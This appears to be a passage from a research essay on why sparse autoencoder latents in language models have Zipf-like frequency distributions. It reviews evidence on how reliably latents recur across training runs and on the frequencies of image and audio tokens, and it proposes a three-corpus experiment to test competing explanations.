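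Song and colleagues are more optimistic. In their best TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average similarity between paired latents was about 0.80, and it rose with firing frequency:

| Firings per million tokens | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 0.74 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Song and colleagues chose the settings for each design that gave the most agreement, which may account for the difference.

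Once the rarest latents are excluded, a latent's frequency only weakly predicts whether it will reappear in other runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in two others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, frequency alone scored 0.61, and six measurements together scored 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

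This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result because Lim and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 per million, and most of the rise in similarity in the table above occurs below that level. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most common latents tended to recur and the rarest did not, but in between, many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. Frequency is least useful for predicting whether a latent will reappear in the middle of the ranking, where researchers usually fit exponents.

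Latents that do reappear seem to have reproducible frequencies. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched latents token by token and found a median correlation of 0.90, against 0.03 or less for the second-best match. Chance similarity cannot explain the matches, because no latent had a match above 0.7 when the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary. An early post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, used random vectors as a similar control and found that the latents without good matches were about as similar to another dictionary as random vectors would be.

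The ranking of the latents that recur is therefore unlikely to be purely accidental. But recurrence is not evidence that latents represent concepts rather than tokens, since a latent for the word "the" should also recur. Disagreement between runs also does not prove that latents are meaningless. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 artificial concepts, its directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The runs had learned different good representations of the same concepts.

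The runs of Lim and colleagues also show how strongly the choice of $k$ can affect frequencies. With $k = 128$, 89% of the 8,192 latents fired often enough for inclusion, compared with only 21% with $k = 256$. The average frequency of the included latents works out to about 1.7% in the first run and 15% in the second, although the language model and text were the same. Few of the latents recurred at the higher setting, so the second run probably trained poorly, but it would still have produced a very different curve.

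### Codes learned from images and sound

The token view ties the curve to language, while the generic view suggests that many kinds of code should produce it. Researchers can test both views with systems that convert images or speech into discrete tokens. These systems assign one code from a learned codebook to each image patch or short stretch of sound, much as each position in a text holds one token.

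Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens*, compared five image tokenizers with natural languages. Single visual tokens did not follow Zipf's law but were closer to a log-normal distribution. Most were about equally common, and nearly the whole vocabulary appeared within the first 100 images. The average fitted exponent was 4.37, against 1.71 for words. These values are consistent with most visual tokens being about equally common only if they are density exponents, in which case $s$ is about 0.3 for visual tokens and 1.4 for words. Sequences of three or more tokens fitted a power law better.

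A learned code therefore does not automatically have Zipfian frequencies, which counts against the broadest version of the generic view. The comparison with SAEs is loose because an SAE uses many latents at once. Han and colleagues found that image SAEs can also have very unequal frequencies, at least when they kept only the strongest latents in each picture.

Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, tested 13 systems that compress speech into tokens. They used three collections of recordings, one of them in Japanese, Korean and English, and measured each collection without added noise, with white noise, and with recorded background noise. The collection accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in the fitted exponent, while the noise condition accounted for 27.8% and the broad type of system for 13.4%.

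White noise often made the curve steeper, because the codes concentrated on fewer tokens. In the three systems with a single large codebook, noise as loud as the speech lowered the average density exponent by 1.02, from about 3.2. This corresponds to a rise in $s$ from about 0.46 to 0.86, closer to the Zipf's law value of 1. Closeness to $s = 1$ is therefore not a reliable sign that a code has captured the content of language, although the two systems closest to it on clean speech were trained to capture meaning.

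Recordings of different speakers and languages gave almost the same exponent, so a stable exponent for SAEs would not show that the same latents were common in every text.

### A design with three corpora

Most frequency studies use similar text to train the language model, train the dictionary, and count feature firings. Varying these three corpora separately would distinguish the explanations better than fitting the frequency distribution again. The design below is a proposed experiment, not a published one, and its predictions are inferences from the four explanations.

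If a topic such as beekeeping makes up 0.1% of each corpus, an experimenter can raise its share to 1% in one corpus at a time by replacing randomly chosen documents with ones about beekeeping, keeping the corpus the same length. The tokenizer must stay the same, because a new one would change the token counts everywhere.

| Explanation | Ten times as common in the counting corpus | Ten times as common in the dictionary corpus | Ten times as common in the model corpus | Whole curve |
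|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's concepts | Topic latents fire about ten times as often | Rarer topic concepts gain latents, while existing latents fire as before | The model learns finer topic concepts, some of which gain latents, while existing latents fire as before | Almost unchanged |
| Word and token counts | Topic latents fire about ten times as often, if the topic's words do too | More of the topic's words gain latents, while existing latents fire as before | No change | Almost unchanged |
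| Dictionary training | Topic latents fire about ten times as often | Existing topic latents change frequency, through splitting, absorption or extra updates | Little change | Almost unchanged |
| Generic random process | Whichever latents respond to the topic fire about ten times as often | No more change than between two seeds | No more change than between two seeds | Almost unchanged |

The predictions for the counting corpus are the same because both networks are already fixed. If a latent fires on a share $u$ of beekeeping tokens and a share $v$ of all others, its frequency is

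$$f = \tau u + (1-\tau)v$$

where $\tau$ is the topic's share of the text. A latent that fires on 5% of beekeeping tokens and 0.001% of others becomes 8.5 times as frequent when $\tau$ rises from 0.1% to 1%. A comma latent that fires equally often on both kinds of text does not change. This part of the experiment checks how specific the latents are, and it needs no new training.

Adding text can help separate concepts from words if the text comes in two versions. One could describe beekeeping without its usual words, and the other could use "hive", "queen" and "swarm" in documents on other subjects. A latent for the concept should respond mainly to the first version, and a latent for the words mainly to the second. The test is less decisive against the view that a latent pools many wordings, because the descriptions may still contain less obvious words from that pool.

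Changing the dictionary corpus while keeping the counting corpus fixed tests whether SAE training affects the measured frequencies. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with ten groups of concepts whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. The number of latents per group was proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so the most common group had 34% of the samples but about 47% of the latents. If this relation held for a rare topic, making the topic ten times as common in the dictionary corpus would give it about 25 times as many latents. In the tiling model of Michaud and colleagues, with $\beta = 0.5$, it would have about 4.6 times as many. If the latents divide the same occurrences among themselves, each would fire about 4% as often as before on the counting corpus in the first case and 22% as often in the second.

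But the concept view also predicts more latents, so counting the new ones is not enough. Anthropic found that SAEs learn concepts above a frequency threshold, so a tenfold increase could let them learn concepts a tenth as common. With $s = 1$, that could mean up to ten times as many topic latents. It is more important to check whether the old latents, such as one for beekeeping in general, keep their frequencies. The training view predicts that these frequencies will change, but not in which direction, because extra updates could push them up while splitting pushes them down.

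A TopK SAE is not ideal for this test because only $k$ of its latents can fire at once. Adding new latents could therefore make existing ones fire less often, even if each new latent represented a real concept. Repeating the test with a JumpReLU SAE, which has no such limit, would help.

Varying the model corpus is the clearest way to separate the effect of concepts from that of words. A language model trained on more text about beekeeping may distinguish concepts that another model merges, while the words stay equally common in the dictionary and counting corpora. The dictionary might still miss those concepts if they are rare in its own training text, so researchers should also make the topic more common in both the model and dictionary corpora. The extra dictionary text should add more latents for the model trained on more beekeeping text if concepts matter, but the same number for both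 models if only token counts matter.

This requires two language models, two corpora for training the dictionaries, and several seeds for each combination. The models and corpora could be small. Five seeds would give 20 dictionaries, each trained with its own data order, to measure how much latents vary for reasons unrelated to the topic. Latents should be matched by the tokens on which they fire, because directions in separately trained language models are not comparable. A second topic of the same size, left unchanged, would show the general effects of retraining.

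### Why individual latents reveal more than the curve

A rank-frequency curve does not show which latent is at which rank. It would be identical if any number of latents exchanged frequencies, which is why all four rows of the table predict almost no change in the whole curve.

Suppose a dictionary follows Zipf's law with $s = 1$, and 30 beekeeping latents are near rank 10,000. If they become ten times as frequent, they move to about rank 1,000, and the latents they overtake each drop by at most 30 places. Between those ranks, the exponent rises only from 1.00 to about 1.01, which is far too small to notice given how widely published exponents vary. Better statistical tests of the curve would not help, because the experiment barely changes the curve.

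Changing many topics would not necessarily change the slope of the rank-frequency curve. If a tenth of the latents, chosen without regard to rank, each became ten times as frequent, thousands would change rank substantially. But the slope could stay the same, because a power law keeps its exponent when random factors multiply its frequencies. Tracking the frequencies of individual latents would reveal the change.

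Which latents change after an intervention is also harder for an explanation to match by adjusting a parameter. A tree of latents can fit any published exponent, but it cannot predict a change in the beekeeping latents rather than the chess latents unless someone specifies what its branches represent.

### Results that would refute each explanation

In the strict version of the concept view, a latent fires as often as its concept occurs. This version would fail if changing only the dictionary corpus greatly changed the frequency of the general beekeeping latent, by more than the variation between seeds. In a looser version, the model's learned concepts determine which latents exist. That version would fail if dictionaries gained the same topic latents regardless of how much text about the topic the language model was trained on. If a random network produced a similar curve, the curve would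 no longer be evidence for learned concepts, but the trained network's latents could still reflect them.

Token counts cannot be a complete explanation if the curve stays steep with random embeddings, if topic latents respond just as well to passages without the topic's usual words, or if changing only the model's training corpus repeatedly creates new topic latents.

The decisive test of the strong training view is to train a dictionary on equally common concepts. A flat frequency curve would refute the view for that SAE design, and the near-perfect TopK result suggests that TopK SAEs would produce one. The weaker view would be wrong if individual latents had the same frequencies on fixed text regardless of the dictionary's training corpus, $k$ or SAE design. The effects of $k$ already make that very unlikely.

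The generic view is harder to refute because it predicts little about particular latents. If it means that chance determines which latents are common, the reproducible activations that Lim and colleagues found are strong evidence against it, at least for the latents that recur. A random process could still operate on real structure, for example by dividing nested concepts at irregular depths. The generic view would then describe how concepts or training produce the curve, and would no longer compete with those explanations.

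The results will probably support more than one explanation. Suppose that adding beekeeping text to the dictionary's training corpus makes the general beekeeping latent fire a third less often on the same text, and that using a language model with more knowledge of beekeeping produces several new latents for finer concepts. The model's concepts would then help determine which latents exist, and the dictionary's training data would help determine how often they fire. If the new latents fired only half as often on passages without words such as "hive", word counts would also be part of the explanation.
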